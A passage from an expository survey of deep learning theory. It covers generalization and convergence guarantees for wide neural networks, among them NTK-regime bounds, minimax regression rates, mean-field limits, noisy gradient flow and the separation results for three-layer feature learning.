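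Cao and Gu (2019), in *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks*, used this to bound the error of SGD on deep ReLU networks. Their SGD uses each of $n$ examples once, with logistic loss, and returns one of the $n$ weight vectors along the path at random. Let $\mathcal F_R$ be the set of linear models in which each layer's weights move by at most $R/\sqrt m$. If the width is at least $n^7$ times a polynomial in $R$ and $L$, the expected misclassification rate is at most

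$$\inf_{f\in\mathcal F_R}\ \frac4n\sum_{i=1}^n\log\big(1+e^{-y_if(x_i)}\big)\;+\;O\Big(\frac{LR}{\sqrt n}\Big),$$

plus a term of order $\sqrt{\log(1/\delta)/n}$, where $\delta$ is the probability of an unlucky start.

Each example is new to the network when SGD reaches it, so its loss just before the step is an unbiased estimate of the current true risk. The average of these $n$ losses therefore estimates the average true risk along the path. To bound their sum, Cao and Gu show that the loss $\ell_i$ on each example is almost convex near the start, because it is a convex function of a nearly linear one. For convex losses, the comparison with a fixed point $\theta^*$ that Ji and Telgarsky also use gives

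$$\sum_i\ell_i(\theta_i)\ \le\ \sum_i\ell_i(\theta^*)+\frac{\|\theta_1-\theta^*\|^2}{2\eta}+\frac\eta2\sum_i\|\nabla\ell_i(\theta_i)\|^2 .$$

In their scaling, the squared distance is at most of order $LR^2/m$ and each squared gradient at most of order $Lm$. A step size of order $R/(m\sqrt n)$ makes both extra terms of order $LR\sqrt n$, and dividing by $n$ gives $LR/\sqrt n$.

The required $R$ depends on the labels. Let $\bar K$ be the infinite-width limit of the tangent kernel matrix divided by $m$, and $y$ the vector of labels. Cao and Gu derive a second bound, of order $L\sqrt{y^\top\bar K^{-1}y/n}$ up to logarithms, for sufficiently wide networks. This bound is small if $y$ lies mostly along eigenvectors of $\bar K$ with large eigenvalues. For random labels, $y^\top\bar K^{-1}y$ is on average the trace of $\bar K^{-1}$, which is at least $2n/(L+2)$. The bound is then at least of order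 $\sqrt L$ and gives no guarantee, as expected, because random labels cannot be predicted from the inputs.

### Classification with a margin

If the gradients at the start separate the two classes with margin $\gamma$, then $R$ only has to be of order $1/\gamma$, up to logarithms, and the bound becomes $L/(\gamma\sqrt n)$. This bound can be improved because the squared gradient of the logistic loss is at most proportional to the loss. The last sum in the inequality above is then a small multiple of the sum on the left, even at a constant step size, and the error falls to $L^2/(\gamma^2n)$. In 2019, Ji and Telgarsky proved this faster rate for SGD with fresh examples on networks with one hidden layer, and Chen and colleagues proved it for deep networks.

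Full-batch gradient descent uses every example at every step, so the training loss is no longer an unbiased estimate of the true loss. A proof has to bound the gap between the two for all the weights that training might reach. Li and colleagues do this for deep ReLU networks and show that the true logistic loss, averaged over the training steps, is at most of order $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$.

They measure the reachable set of networks by its Rademacher complexity $\mathcal C$, which is how well its members can match random signs on $n$ inputs. For networks whose weights stay within a distance $\rho$ of a reference point, $\mathcal C$ is about $\rho/\sqrt n$. For smooth losses, up to logarithms and a term that depends on the largest possible loss,

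$$R(\theta)-\widehat R(\theta)\ \lesssim\ \sqrt{\widehat R(\theta)}\;\mathcal C+\mathcal C^2 .$$

While the training loss is large, the first term is of order $1/\sqrt n$. Training brings the loss down to order $1/n$, after which both terms are of order $1/n$. All six powers of $L$ come from bounding the largest loss on any possible input.

The table lists the bounds for full-batch gradient descent that Li and colleagues compare, but leaves out logarithmic factors. It includes Lei and colleagues' 2026 result for networks with one hidden layer.

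| Result | Network | Bound on the true risk |
|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky, 2019 | ReLU, $L=1$ | $1/(\gamma^2\sqrt n)$ |
| Chen and colleagues, 2019 | deep ReLU, very wide | $L^{3/2}/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ |
| Taheri and colleagues, 2025 | deep, smooth activation | $e^{O(L)}/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Lei and colleagues, 2026 | ReLU, $L=1$ | $1/(\gamma^2n)$ |
| Li and colleagues, 2025 | deep ReLU | $L^6/(\gamma^2n)$ |

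According to Li and colleagues, earlier lower bounds rule out a better dependence on $n$ and $\gamma$, except for logarithmic factors. The dependence on depth is probably not optimal. Because of the factor $L^6$, the new bound is smaller than Chen and colleagues' bound only when $n$ exceeds $L^9/\gamma^2$, which is about two million examples for $L=3$ and $\gamma=0.1$.

On the noisy 2-XOR data described earlier, Li and colleagues measured a test error of about $0.15\,d^2/n$ for one hidden layer. The theorem's bound has the same dependence on $d$ and $n$, but a much larger constant. For $d=6$, where there are only 64 different inputs, the guaranteed margin brings the bound below 1 only beyond 130,000 examples.

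### Regression at the best possible rate

For squared loss, the guarantee depends on two properties of the infinite-width kernel $K$. Let $\lambda_1\ge\lambda_2\ge\dots$ be the eigenvalues of the operator that turns a function $g$ into $\mathbb E[K(\cdot,X)\,g(X)]$, and let $a_i$ be the coefficients of the target $f^*$ in the corresponding eigenfunctions. The two conditions are

$$\sum_i\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\lambda}\le c\,\lambda^{-\gamma}\ \text{ for all }\lambda>0,\qquad\qquad \sum_i\frac{a_i^2}{\lambda_i^{2\beta}}\le B^2 .$$

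The first condition is the capacity condition, where $\gamma$ now denotes a number between 0 and 1 instead of the margin. The sum is the effective dimension of the kernel at level $\lambda$, which is roughly the number of eigenvalues above $\lambda$. Eigenvalues that decay like $i^{-1/\gamma}$ satisfy the condition, and every bounded kernel satisfies it with $\gamma=1$. The second is the source condition, whose exponent $\beta$ measures how smooth the target is relative to the kernel; $\beta=\tfrac12$ means the target belongs to the kernel's function space.

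After $T$ steps of size $\eta$, gradient descent with this kernel has learned the components with eigenvalues above about $1/(\eta T)$. The components it has not learned contribute at most about $(\eta T)^{-2\beta}$ to the squared error. It has learned about $(\eta T)^\gamma$ components, and the noise adds an error of order $1/n$ to each. The two contributions are equal when $\eta T=n^{1/(2\beta+\gamma)}$, and the squared error is then of order

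$$n^{-2\beta/(2\beta+\gamma)} .$$

This is the minimax rate under the two conditions. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent Methods with Deep Neural Networks* proves that gradient descent and SGD on deep ReLU networks both reach it, up to logarithmic factors, if $2\beta+\gamma>1$. The proof replaces the trained network with its linear model, then with regression using the finite network's random kernel, and finally with regression using $K$. The squared error of each replacement shrinks like $m^{-1/3}$.

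Earlier proofs for one hidden layer treated the random kernel as an average of $m$ independent terms, one per neuron. In a deep network the terms are not independent, because every gradient also contains the weights of other layers. The new proof instead compares the predictions of gradient descent run with both kernels on the same data, which differ by at most about $(\eta T)^2$ times the largest difference between the kernels.

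When inputs are distributed uniformly on the unit sphere, the eigenvalues decay like $i^{-d/(d-1)}$, so $\gamma=(d-1)/d$, and a target with $r$ derivatives has $\beta=r/d$. The rate is then $n^{-2r/(2r+d-1)}$, which is Stone's formula for a surface of dimension $d-1$. For merely Lipschitz targets, with $r=1$, this is the best possible rate on the sphere. If $d=10$ and $r=5$, then $\beta=\tfrac12$, $\gamma=0.9$ and the squared error is of order $n^{-0.53}$, so halving it takes 3.7 times as much data.

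In this example, gradient descent takes about $n^{0.53}$ steps, computing $n$ gradients at each step. SGD takes about $n^{1.05}$ steps, computing one gradient at each, so it makes little more than one pass through the data. SGD therefore needs less computation than gradient descent, unlike in the bounds on training loss.

The width is as impractical as in the theorems on training loss. For gradient descent it must be at least of order

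$$L^{14}\max\Big\{L^8d^3\,n^{7/(2\beta+\gamma)},\ n^{(6\beta+12)/(2\beta+\gamma)}\Big\},$$

which grows like $n^{7.9}$ in the example. The formal statement also needs about $2\times10^{10}$ examples for a 90% chance of success, and at that size a network with three hidden layers would need about $10^{88}$ neurons per layer.

### ReLU and smooth activations

*Minimax-Optimal Generalization Bounds for Smooth Deep Neural Networks* proves the same rate in $n$ for activations such as tanh, again for both gradient descent and SGD, but the required width grows more slowly with $n$. With $\beta=\tfrac12$ and $\gamma=1$, the rate is $n^{-1/2}$, and gradient descent needs a width of order $n^{2.5}$, compared with $n^{7.5}$ for ReLU. The squared difference between the network and the kernel shrinks like $1/m$ instead of $m^{-1/3}$, because no neurons switch on or off.

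The bounds for ReLU depend better on depth than those for smooth activations. For smooth activations, both the required width and the error bound contain a factor $C^L$, where $C$ depends on the activation, so extra width cannot remove this factor from the error bound. For ReLU, depth affects only the required width, which grows polynomially with depth.

To get a polynomial bound for ReLU, the proof had to extend estimates from the training inputs to the whole sphere. It uses a grid on the sphere fine enough that the outputs at neighbouring points stay close even if every layer multiplies their difference by a constant factor. The number of grid points is exponential in $L$, but its logarithm is only of order $dL$, up to a factor of $\log m$. Since the probability that the estimates fail at a given point is exponentially small in a power of the width, the width only has to exceed a power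 of this logarithm.

Both papers describe their results as the first of their kind, and for plain deep networks they are. *Generalization Ability of Wide Residual Networks* (2023) had already obtained the minimax rate for ReLU networks with skip connections and targets in the kernel's function space, but its result is for gradient flow and does not specify the width. *Gradient Descent Finds Over-Parameterized Neural Networks with Sharp Generalization for Nonparametric Regression* (2024) covers plain networks with one hidden layer and the same kind of target, and gives a width of about $n^{6.6}d^{5/2}$ when $\gamma=0.9$.

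All these regression results assume that training stops early. *Generalization Ability of Wide Neural Networks on ℝ* (2023) shows the effect of continuing, for a network with one input and one hidden layer. If gradient flow on $n$ examples stops at a time of order $n^{2/3}$, the squared error is of order $n^{-2/3}$. If it continues until the network fits every label, the network nearly joins neighbouring data points by straight lines. With label noise of variance $s^2$, such a function has an average squared error of about $\tfrac23s^2$, however large $n$ is. The minimax-rate theorems therefore apply at an earlier stage of training than the theorems on zero training loss.

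### Deep and shallow kernels learn the same functions

Neither the exponent of the minimax rate nor the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on $L$. *Deep Equals Shallow for ReLU Networks in Kernel Regimes* (Bietti and Bach, 2020) proves this for inputs distributed uniformly on the sphere. The kernel is then a function $\kappa(u)$ of the cosine $u$ between two inputs. Its eigenfunctions are the spherical harmonics, polynomials whose degree $k$ is analogous to a frequency.

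Their theorem says that the decay of the eigenvalues depends only on how smooth $\kappa$ is at the two ends, $u=1$ and $u=-1$. If the expansion of $\kappa(1-t)$ for small $t$ contains a power $t^\nu$ that is not a whole number, the eigenvalues decay like $k^{-d-2\nu+1}$, apart from special cases in which the two ends cancel. The kernel of a deep ReLU network consists of sums, products and compositions of two functions:

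$$\kappa_1(1-t)=1-t+\frac{2\sqrt2}{3\pi}t^{3/2}+\dots,\qquad \kappa_0(1-t)=1-\frac{\sqrt2}\pi\,t^{1/2}+\dots$$

The first describes how one layer changes the correlation between two inputs, and the second describes how much their sets of active neurons overlap. The lowest fractional power is the $t^{1/2}$ in $\kappa_0$. Adding a layer replaces $t$ with $t$ plus higher powers, so the $t^{1/2}$ term remains and $\nu=\tfrac12$ at every depth. The eigenvalues therefore decay like $k^{-d}$. Since there are about $k^{d-1}$ harmonics up to degree $k$, this gives the decay $i^{-d/(d-1)}$ used above.

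Depth still changes the constant in front of $k^{-d}$, which grows in proportion to $L$ if the kernel's diagonal is scaled to 1. A deeper network can therefore have a narrower kernel peak, and so separate two close curves, without improving the rate. Depth also removes the restriction on odd functions that affects shallow networks without biases, but adding a bias does the same.

Bietti and Bach also compared the kernels by regression on 50,000 real images. On MNIST, the tangent kernels of networks with one, two, three and four hidden layers reached test accuracies of 98.49%, 98.53%, 98.49% and 98.46%. On Fashion-MNIST, a harder set of clothing images, accuracy fell slightly with depth, from 90.65% to 90.50%. The Laplace kernel $e^{-\|x-x'\|}$, which has the same eigenvalue decay but does not come from a network, did almost as well, with 98.39% on MNIST and 90.38% on Fashion-MNIST.

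The 2026 theorem for ReLU makes even less use of depth than its kernel would allow. The neurons of the last hidden layer are initialized in pairs that cancel, so the gradients for all earlier layers are exactly zero at the start. Only the weights entering the last hidden layer contribute to the kernel, and the earlier layers act as a fixed random transformation of the input.

With activations such as tanh, the eigenvalues decay so fast that a target with a kink does not satisfy the source condition for any $\beta>0$, so the theorem for smooth activations does not apply to it. Bietti and Bach's result does not rule out benefits of depth for convolutional networks.

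### Simple functions that the kernel learns slowly

The source condition gives faster rates for smoother targets, but not for targets that are simple in other ways. A single neuron $\sigma(w^\top x)$ has only $d$ parameters, but its kink means it counts as having slightly less than $\tfrac32$ derivatives. Putting $r=\tfrac32$ into the formula for the sphere gives a rate of about $n^{-3/(d+2)}$. At this rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data for $d=10$ and 17 billion times as much for $d=100$. Fitting the $d$ weights directly takes only about twice as much.

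The kernel learns most of the neuron from relatively few examples but needs far more to learn the rest. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) proves that when inputs are uniform on the sphere and the number of examples is well above $d^\ell$ but well below $d^{\ell+1}$, kernel methods can fit at most a polynomial of degree $\ell$. A kernel that depends only on angles treats all directions alike, so it must estimate all of the roughly $d^\ell$ coefficients of degree $\ell$, even if the target varies in only one direction. With $d=100$ and 50,000 examples, it can fit at most a quadratic polynomial. The best quadratic approximation to a neuron without a bias misses about 3% of the neuron's variance. The neuron's cubic part is zero, so reducing this error requires around $d^4$ examples, or 100 million.

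A wide enough network is also necessary. Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, consider sums $\sum_ju_jf_j(x)$ with random features $f_j$, where training sets only the coefficients $u_j$. The inputs are Gaussian, and the target is one ReLU neuron with a bias and a weight vector of length $d^2$. To get the squared error below $1/50$, either the number of features or the largest coefficient must be exponential in $d$. This holds for almost any features, including those computed by deep networks. The accuracy is demanding because the target neuron's pre-activation has a standard deviation of $d^2$, but gradient methods that train a single neuron directly can learn this target easily.

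Kernel methods need fewer examples if the inputs vary mainly in the few directions on which the target depends, as Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020) show in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*. Images may have this structure, which would explain the high accuracies of kernel methods on MNIST. In their experiments, changes to the training inputs that weakened this structure hurt kernel methods much more than trained networks.

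## What is proven when the weights move far from their starting point?

When the weights move far from their starting point, the tangent kernel changes and most of the wide-network proofs no longer apply. The theorems that cover this case are weaker or concern modified forms of training. If gradient flow converges in an infinitely wide network, it converges to a global minimum, but nobody has proved that it converges in general. A 2026 theorem bounds the training loss of finite deep networks if the activation is smooth and training adds random noise to the gradient. Other theorems show that a second hidden layer can greatly reduce the number of examples needed to learn certain functions, though they assume that the layers are trained one at a time.

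### Neurons as a probability distribution

How far the weights of a very wide network move depends on the scale of its output. Take one hidden layer and average over the neurons:

$$f_\theta(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^m v_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x).$$

In the kernel regime, the sum over neurons is multiplied by $1/\sqrt m$, and each neuron moves by only about $1/\sqrt m$. If the factor is $1/m$ instead, a typical neuron has to move by order 1.

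The order of the neurons does not matter, so the distribution $\rho$ of the pairs $(v_j,w_j)$ determines the network. As $m$ grows, this distribution can approach a continuous one, and the output becomes $f_\rho(x)=\int v\,\sigma(w^\top x)\,d\rho(v,w)$, which is called the mean-field limit. The output is linear in $\rho$, so the squared loss is convex in $\rho$. A network of $m$ neurons drawn at random from the best distribution has an expected risk at most $K/m$ above the optimum, where $K$ is the mean squared output of one such neuron.

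Convexity in $\rho$ doesn't settle the matter, because training cannot make probability jump from one place to another. It can only move each neuron continuously. Let

$$\Psi_\rho(v,w)=\mathbb E\big[(f_\rho(X)-Y)\,v\,\sigma(w^\top X)\big],$$

which is half the rate at which the risk changes as one adds neurons with weights $(v,w)$. With time suitably rescaled, each neuron moves in the direction $-\nabla\Psi_\rho$, and the distribution follows

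$$\partial_s\rho=\nabla\cdot(\rho\,\nabla\Psi_\rho).$$

This equation is a Wasserstein gradient flow, which means the distribution moves in the direction that reduces the loss fastest relative to the Wasserstein distance. That distance measures how far probability must be moved to turn one distribution into another.

Mei, Montanari and Phan-Minh Nguyen proved in 2018 that SGD with fresh examples follows this flow for bounded activations, which exclude ReLU. Viet Nguyen works through their proof in *On the Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Neural Networks*. For step size $\eta$ and $D$ parameters per neuron, the risk after training time $T$ differs from its mean-field value by at most about

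$$C\,e^{CT}\sqrt{D\max(1/m,\eta)},$$

up to logarithms. The exponential comes from a worst-case estimate of how deviations feed on each other. Even if $C$ were 1, a training time of 10 would require a width well above $e^{20}$, or about 500 million neurons.

### Why the limit must be optimal

Chizat and Bach (2018) proved in *On the Global Convergence of Gradient Descent for Over-parameterized Models* that if the mean-field flow converges, its limit is a global minimum. The theorem requires the initial weights to cover all directions in weight space.

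The flow stops when $\nabla\Psi_\rho=0$ wherever there are neurons, but this alone does not guarantee optimality. A distribution is optimal when $\Psi_\rho=0$ wherever there are neurons and $\Psi_\rho\ge0$ everywhere else, so that no additional neuron would help. With ReLU, stopping guarantees the first of these two conditions but not the second. Multiplying both $v$ and $w$ by $\lambda>0$ multiplies the neuron's output by $\lambda^2$, so $\Psi_\rho(\lambda v,\lambda w)=\lambda^2\Psi_\rho(v,w)$. Differentiating in $\lambda$ shows that $\Psi_\rho$ is zero wherever its gradient is.

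A stationary distribution can therefore fail to be optimal only if $\Psi_\rho$ is negative in some direction that contains no neurons. But the flow moves neurons continuously, so a distribution that starts out covering every direction continues to do so. Some neurons therefore always lie where $\Psi_\rho$ is negative, and they grow exponentially because the downhill direction there points away from the origin. This growth moves the network away from any stationary distribution that is not optimal.

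Only infinitely many neurons can cover every direction. If the flow converges, the theorem guarantees that the risk tends to its minimum as width and time go to infinity together, at any relative speed, but it gives no rate for either. Chizat and Bach consider non-convergence unlikely in practice but could not rule it out.

ReLU needs separate treatment because its kink makes the velocity of the neurons discontinuous. Chizat and Bach replace each weight $u$ with the signed square $u|u|$ and fix the signs of the output weights. The network can still represent the same functions, but its output is now differentiable in the parameters, and the theorem applies under a further technical condition on $\Psi_\rho$. In their experiments, they kept the ordinary weights and used minibatch SGD on labels from a ReLU network with four neurons. Training failed with 5 neurons and succeeded with 10 and with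 100, so the infinite width in the proof may be far more than training needs.

### Deeper mean-field networks

In 2020, Huy Tuan Pham and Phan-Minh Nguyen extended this kind of theorem to any depth in *A Note on the Global Convergence of Multilayer Neural Networks*. Independent initial weights are the obstacle, because every neuron in Pham and Nguyen's scaling averages over the layer before it. By the law of large numbers, all neurons in a middle layer then receive the same input. With three or more hidden layers, they can also receive the same gradient, and the layer behaves like a single neuron.

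Pham and Nguyen therefore use correlated initial weights. A neuron's incoming weights form a function on the previous layer, and its outgoing weights form a function on the next layer. They require every possible pair of such functions to occur, at least approximately, among the neurons of each middle layer. Independent weights do not satisfy this condition in networks with two or more hidden layers, although one of their earlier theorems covers two hidden layers with independent weights.

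The proof shows that this diversity lasts for any finite time by running the equations of training backwards. Any pattern of weights at time $s$ comes from some starting pattern, and the initial distribution contains neurons close to that starting pattern. Applying this layer by layer shows that the neurons in the last hidden layer can approximate every function of the input. If the output weights stop moving, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction has zero correlation with all of these functions, so its mean given the input is zero. For a convex loss, this means that no function of the input has a lower risk.

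This argument does not need a convex loss. If the labels have no noise and the loss has zero slope only where its value is zero, the risk tends to zero. But the theorem again assumes that training converges and requires bounded activations such as tanh. For a finite network trained by SGD, one must take the step size to zero, then the width to infinity, then the training time to infinity.

### Rates, finite width and ordinary starts

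According to the literature review in *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026), mean-field theorems with explicit rates for training without noise exist only under restrictive assumptions on the data or the target. Results linking mean-field theory to finite networks have improved. Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) replace the factor $e^{CT}$ with a polynomial in $T$, but they assume stability and local strong convexity, which networks may lack. Glasgow and Bruna (2026) prove a result that holds uniformly in time, but they assume that the mean-field loss converges.

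Under suitable conditions, adding Gaussian noise to the movement of each neuron makes the loss plus $1/\beta$ times an entropy term converge at an exponential rate under the mean-field flow. Here $\beta$ is the inverse temperature, so a large $\beta$ means little noise. The only general estimates of the rate shrink exponentially in $\beta$. If the noise is lowered gradually, the known bound on the loss at time $s$ falls only like $\log\log s/\log s$, which is 0.19 at time $10^6$ and 0.12 at time $10^{12}$.

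The mean-field theorems also assume a different scaling from the standard initialisation. With the standard initialisation and small steps, an infinitely wide network trains in the kernel regime, so the theorems don't describe the infinite-width network that ordinary software approximates.

### Noise that keeps the kernel well conditioned

Tsipory and colleagues take another approach, which works at finite width and for standard initial weights. They add Gaussian noise and weight decay to gradient flow. With $\mathcal L=\tfrac12\widehat R$ and Brownian motion $Z_s$, the weights follow

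$$d\theta_s=-\nabla\mathcal L(\theta_s)\,ds-\frac1\beta\Lambda\theta_s\,ds+\sqrt{\frac2\beta}\,dZ_s,\qquad\theta_0\sim\mathcal N(0,\Lambda^{-1}).$$

The same diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ sets the initial variances and the weight decay. If the loss were constant, the noise and the decay would therefore balance, and the weights would keep their initial distribution $p_0$. When the loss varies with the weights, the stationary distribution is $p_\infty=e^{-\beta\mathcal L}p_0/Z$, where $Z$ makes the total probability 1.

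The proof compares the distribution $p_s$ at time $s$ with $p_0$. It uses a form of the second law of thermodynamics: such a process never moves further from its stationary distribution. The idea is easiest to see if the loss is at most $M$ for all weights. At the start, $p_0/p_\infty=Ze^{\beta\mathcal L}\le Ze^{\beta M}$. The largest value of $p_s/p_\infty$ cannot increase with time, so the same bound holds for $p_s$. Multiplying by $p_\infty/p_0\le1/Z$ gives

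$$p_s\le e^{\beta M}p_0\quad\text{at all times }s.$$

An event with probability $q$ at the start therefore has probability at most $e^{\beta M}q$ at any later time. A network's loss is not bounded over all weights, so Tsipory and colleagues replace the maximum by averages. For any non-negative function $g$ of the weights and any $\alpha>1$,

$$\mathbb E_{p_s}[g]\ \le\ \Big(\mathbb E_{p_0}\big[e^{2(\alpha-1)\beta\mathcal L}\big]\Big)^{\frac1{2\alpha}}\Big(\mathbb E_{p_0}\big[g^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha-1}}\big]\Big)^{\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}}.$$

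Everything on the right concerns the random start. This is the change-of-measure inequality.

The event to exclude is a small eigenvalue of the tangent kernel $K$. Let $\lambda_1$ be the smallest eigenvalue of the expected matrix of inner products between the first hidden layer's features. It is of constant order for random inputs on a sphere if $n$ is polynomial in $d$. At a random start, $\lambda_{\min}(K)$ is at least of order $m\lambda_1$, except with probability about $e^{-cm\lambda_1/n}$, up to logarithms in the exponent. The factor $e^{\beta M}$ cannot make this failure likely if

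$$m\ \gtrsim\ \frac{\beta n}{\lambda_1},$$

which is the theorem's width condition up to logarithms. An earlier bound by Banerjee and colleagues had a failure probability of order $1/m$, which is useless after multiplication by $e^{\beta M}$. Tsipory and colleagues therefore had to sharpen it first.

This result does not limit how far the weights move. Almost every draw from the initial distribution gives a well-conditioned kernel, so training may move the weights from one draw to a completely different one. For weights after the first hidden layer, noise and decay alone would erase the dependence on initial values in a time of order $\beta/m$, and the bound still holds after that.

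### Exponential decay to a floor

The expected loss changes for three reasons:

$$\frac{d}{ds}\mathbb E\mathcal L=\mathbb E\Big[-\|\nabla\mathcal L\|^2+\frac1\beta\Delta\mathcal L-\frac1\beta\langle\nabla\mathcal L,\Lambda\theta\rangle\Big].$$

The first term lowers the loss at a rate of at least $2\lambda_{\min}(K)\mathcal L/n$. The Laplacian $\Delta\mathcal L$ measures how much the noise raises the loss, and the last term is the effect of weight decay. The change-of-measure inequality bounds all of them at every time. For constant depth, equal widths and $\beta$ at least of order $n/\lambda_1$, the result with standard scaling is

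$$\mathbb E\mathcal L(\theta_s)\ \le\ \big(\mathbb E\mathcal L(\theta_0)-\mathcal L_\infty\big)e^{-c\lambda_1ms/n}+\mathcal L_\infty .$$

The exponent does not contain $\beta$. Earlier theorems on noisy training at finite width relied on the distribution approaching $p_\infty$, which can take time exponential in $\beta$. This proof bounds the loss before the distribution gets close to $p_\infty$.

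If $\lambda_1$ is of constant order and the width is large enough, the floor $\mathcal L_\infty$ is about $n/\beta$ for one hidden layer and $n^2/\beta$ for deeper networks. Lowering the floor requires less noise, which in turn requires more width. For $n=1{,}000$ and a floor of 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms, one hidden layer needs $\beta=10^4$ and $10^7$ neurons, while a deeper network needs $\beta=10^7$ and $10^{10}$ neurons per layer. The required widths grow like $n^2$ and $n^3$, compared with $n^{5/3}/d$ and $n^2$ in the best noiseless theorems that Tsipory and colleagues cite for standard scaling. In this analysis, noise therefore lets the weights move far from their starting point but doesn't reduce the width required.

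Any guarantee that covers arbitrary labels must limit the noise. Harel and colleagues proved in 2025 that the gap between true and training loss under such dynamics is at most about $\sqrt{\beta/n}$. If $\beta$ grew more slowly than $n$, this gap would vanish, and a network that fitted random labels would also predict new random labels, which is impossible.

For networks with one hidden layer, switching the noise off can remove the floor on the loss. If $d$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, noisy training followed by plain gradient flow reaches zero loss with probability tending to one, again at a width of about $n^2$. During the gradient flow, the weights stay close to where they were when the noise stopped.

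Tsipory and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer at $\beta = 10n$, $50n$, $100n$ and infinity, and measured the angle between the Jacobian (the matrix of gradients on all training examples) and its initial value. With noise (finite $\beta$), the Jacobian rotated substantially from its initial direction. The loss levelled off at a value proportional to $1/\beta$, and the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix stayed away from zero. This is good evidence that the weights leave the kernel regime, but weaker evidence that the network learns useful features, because noise alone would also rotate the Jacobian.

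The theorem does not cover ReLU because it requires a smooth activation, bounded in the last hidden layer, such as tanh. It also treats depth as a constant and time as continuous, and its noise has the same strength in every direction, unlike minibatch noise. The method fails for mean-field scaling because two conditions conflict: the weight-decay term would require $\beta$ to be at least of order $nm$, while the width condition requires $m$ to exceed $\beta n$. Tsipory and colleagues think the reason may be fundamental, because their proof preserves good properties of the initial weights, whereas mean-field training relies on creating new features that depend on the labels.

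### How a second hidden layer can learn a feature

To show that moving the weights helps on new data, a theorem has to identify the features that training creates. Networks with one hidden layer can provably learn linear features, which are the few input directions that a target depends on. *Provable Guarantees for Nonlinear Feature Learning in Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Nichani, Damian and Lee, 2023) shows that a network with two hidden layers can also learn a quadratic feature.

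They train it layer by layer with full-batch gradient descent:

1. The first hidden layer has random weights and never changes. Let $h(x)$ be its output.
2. The weights into the second hidden layer, which uses ReLU, start at zero and take one large gradient step.
3. New random biases replace the old ones in the second hidden layer, and gradient descent trains the output weights on a fresh set of examples.

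The single step in the middle creates the feature. The network initially outputs zero, so the gradient for neuron $j$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[f^*(X)h(X)]$, with the sign of its output weight $v_j=\pm1$. After the step, the neuron's input on a new example $x$ is, apart from its bias,

$$v_j\,\varphi(x),\qquad \varphi(x)\ \propto\ \mathbb E\big[f^*(X)\,h(X)^\top h(x)\big].$$

All neurons now receive the same number $\varphi(x)$ and activate at different thresholds. Training the output weights then fits a function $q$ of the single variable $\varphi(x)$.

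Averaging over $X$ applies the first layer's kernel to the target, which smooths the target. On a high-dimensional sphere, the kernel multiplies the target's degree-$k$ part by at most about $d^{-k}$, so the lowest degrees dominate $\varphi$. Suppose the target is $g(x^\top Ax)$ and has mean zero, where $A$ is trace-free and has no dominant eigenvalue. In high dimension, $x^\top Ax$ is nearly Gaussian, and $g(x^\top Ax)$ is nearly uncorrelated with any quadratic form orthogonal to $x^\top Ax$. The quadratic part of the target is therefore close to a non-zero multiple of $x^\top Ax$, provided that $g$ has a non-zero average slope. The network learns $x^\top Ax$ as its feature and then learns $g$.

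Unlike kernel regression, which has to estimate the high-degree parts of the target separately, the two-stage network estimates only the low-degree part and obtains the rest by applying $q$ to it. For a polynomial $g$ of fixed degree $p$, the numbers of examples are, up to logarithms:

| Target | Kernel regime | Two hidden layers, trained in stages | For $d=100$ and $p=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $g(w^\top x)$ | $d^p$ | $d$ | $10^6$ and $10^2$ |
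| $g(x^\top Ax)$ | $d^{2p}$ | $d^4$ | $10^{12}$ and $10^8$ |
| $g(x^\top Ax)$, first layer without constant and linear parts | $d^{2p}$ | $d^2$ | $10^{12}$ and $10^4$ |

The rates $d$ and $d^2$ come from an April 2025 revision that sharpened the original theorem. The $d^4$ result allows ReLU in both hidden layers. For $g(w^\top x)$, one hidden layer already achieves a similar rate, so the second layer doesn't improve it. *Learning Hierarchical Polynomials with Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Wang, Nichani and Lee, 2023) extends the quadratic case. For a large class of features of degree $k$, about $d^k$ examples are enough with layer-by-layer training, while kernel methods need about $d^{kp}$.

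### A function that one hidden layer cannot learn efficiently

These comparisons do not by themselves rule out that one hidden layer could do as well with better training. Nichani and colleagues settle this for the target $\sigma(x^\top Ax)$ minus its mean, where half the eigenvalues of $A$ are $1/\sqrt d$ and the other half $-1/\sqrt d$. For one hidden layer to reach a squared error of $\varepsilon$, either the width or the largest weight must be at least of order

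$$\exp\big(c\,\varepsilon^{-1/2}\log(d\varepsilon)\big).$$

A network with two hidden layers, trained as above, achieves an error of order $d^4/n+\sqrt{d/n}+d^{-1/6}$ with widths polynomial in $d$. At an error of $d^{-1/6}$, the lower bound for one hidden layer grows like $\exp(c\,d^{1/12}\log d)$, which is faster than any polynomial. Gradient descent with stable step sizes would need superpolynomially many steps to produce weights that large.

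By contrast, Bietti and Bach found that extra layers do not improve the rate in kernel regimes. The advantage here comes from letting one layer's weights move, and it is asymptotic. Ignoring constants, the term $d^{-1/6}$ falls below 0.1 only when $d$ exceeds a million. An earlier separation of this kind, for functions that indicate whether $x$ lies outside a ball, had a sample bound of $d^{36}$.

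Much greater depth may not extend the advantage in the same way. Nichani and colleagues cite a result that gradient descent can learn a function with a deep network only if a network with two hidden layers can approximate it. Gradient descent often cannot learn the classic examples of functions that only very deep networks can represent efficiently. Nichani and colleagues also leave open what happens when both hidden layers train together, which they describe as incredibly challenging to analyse.
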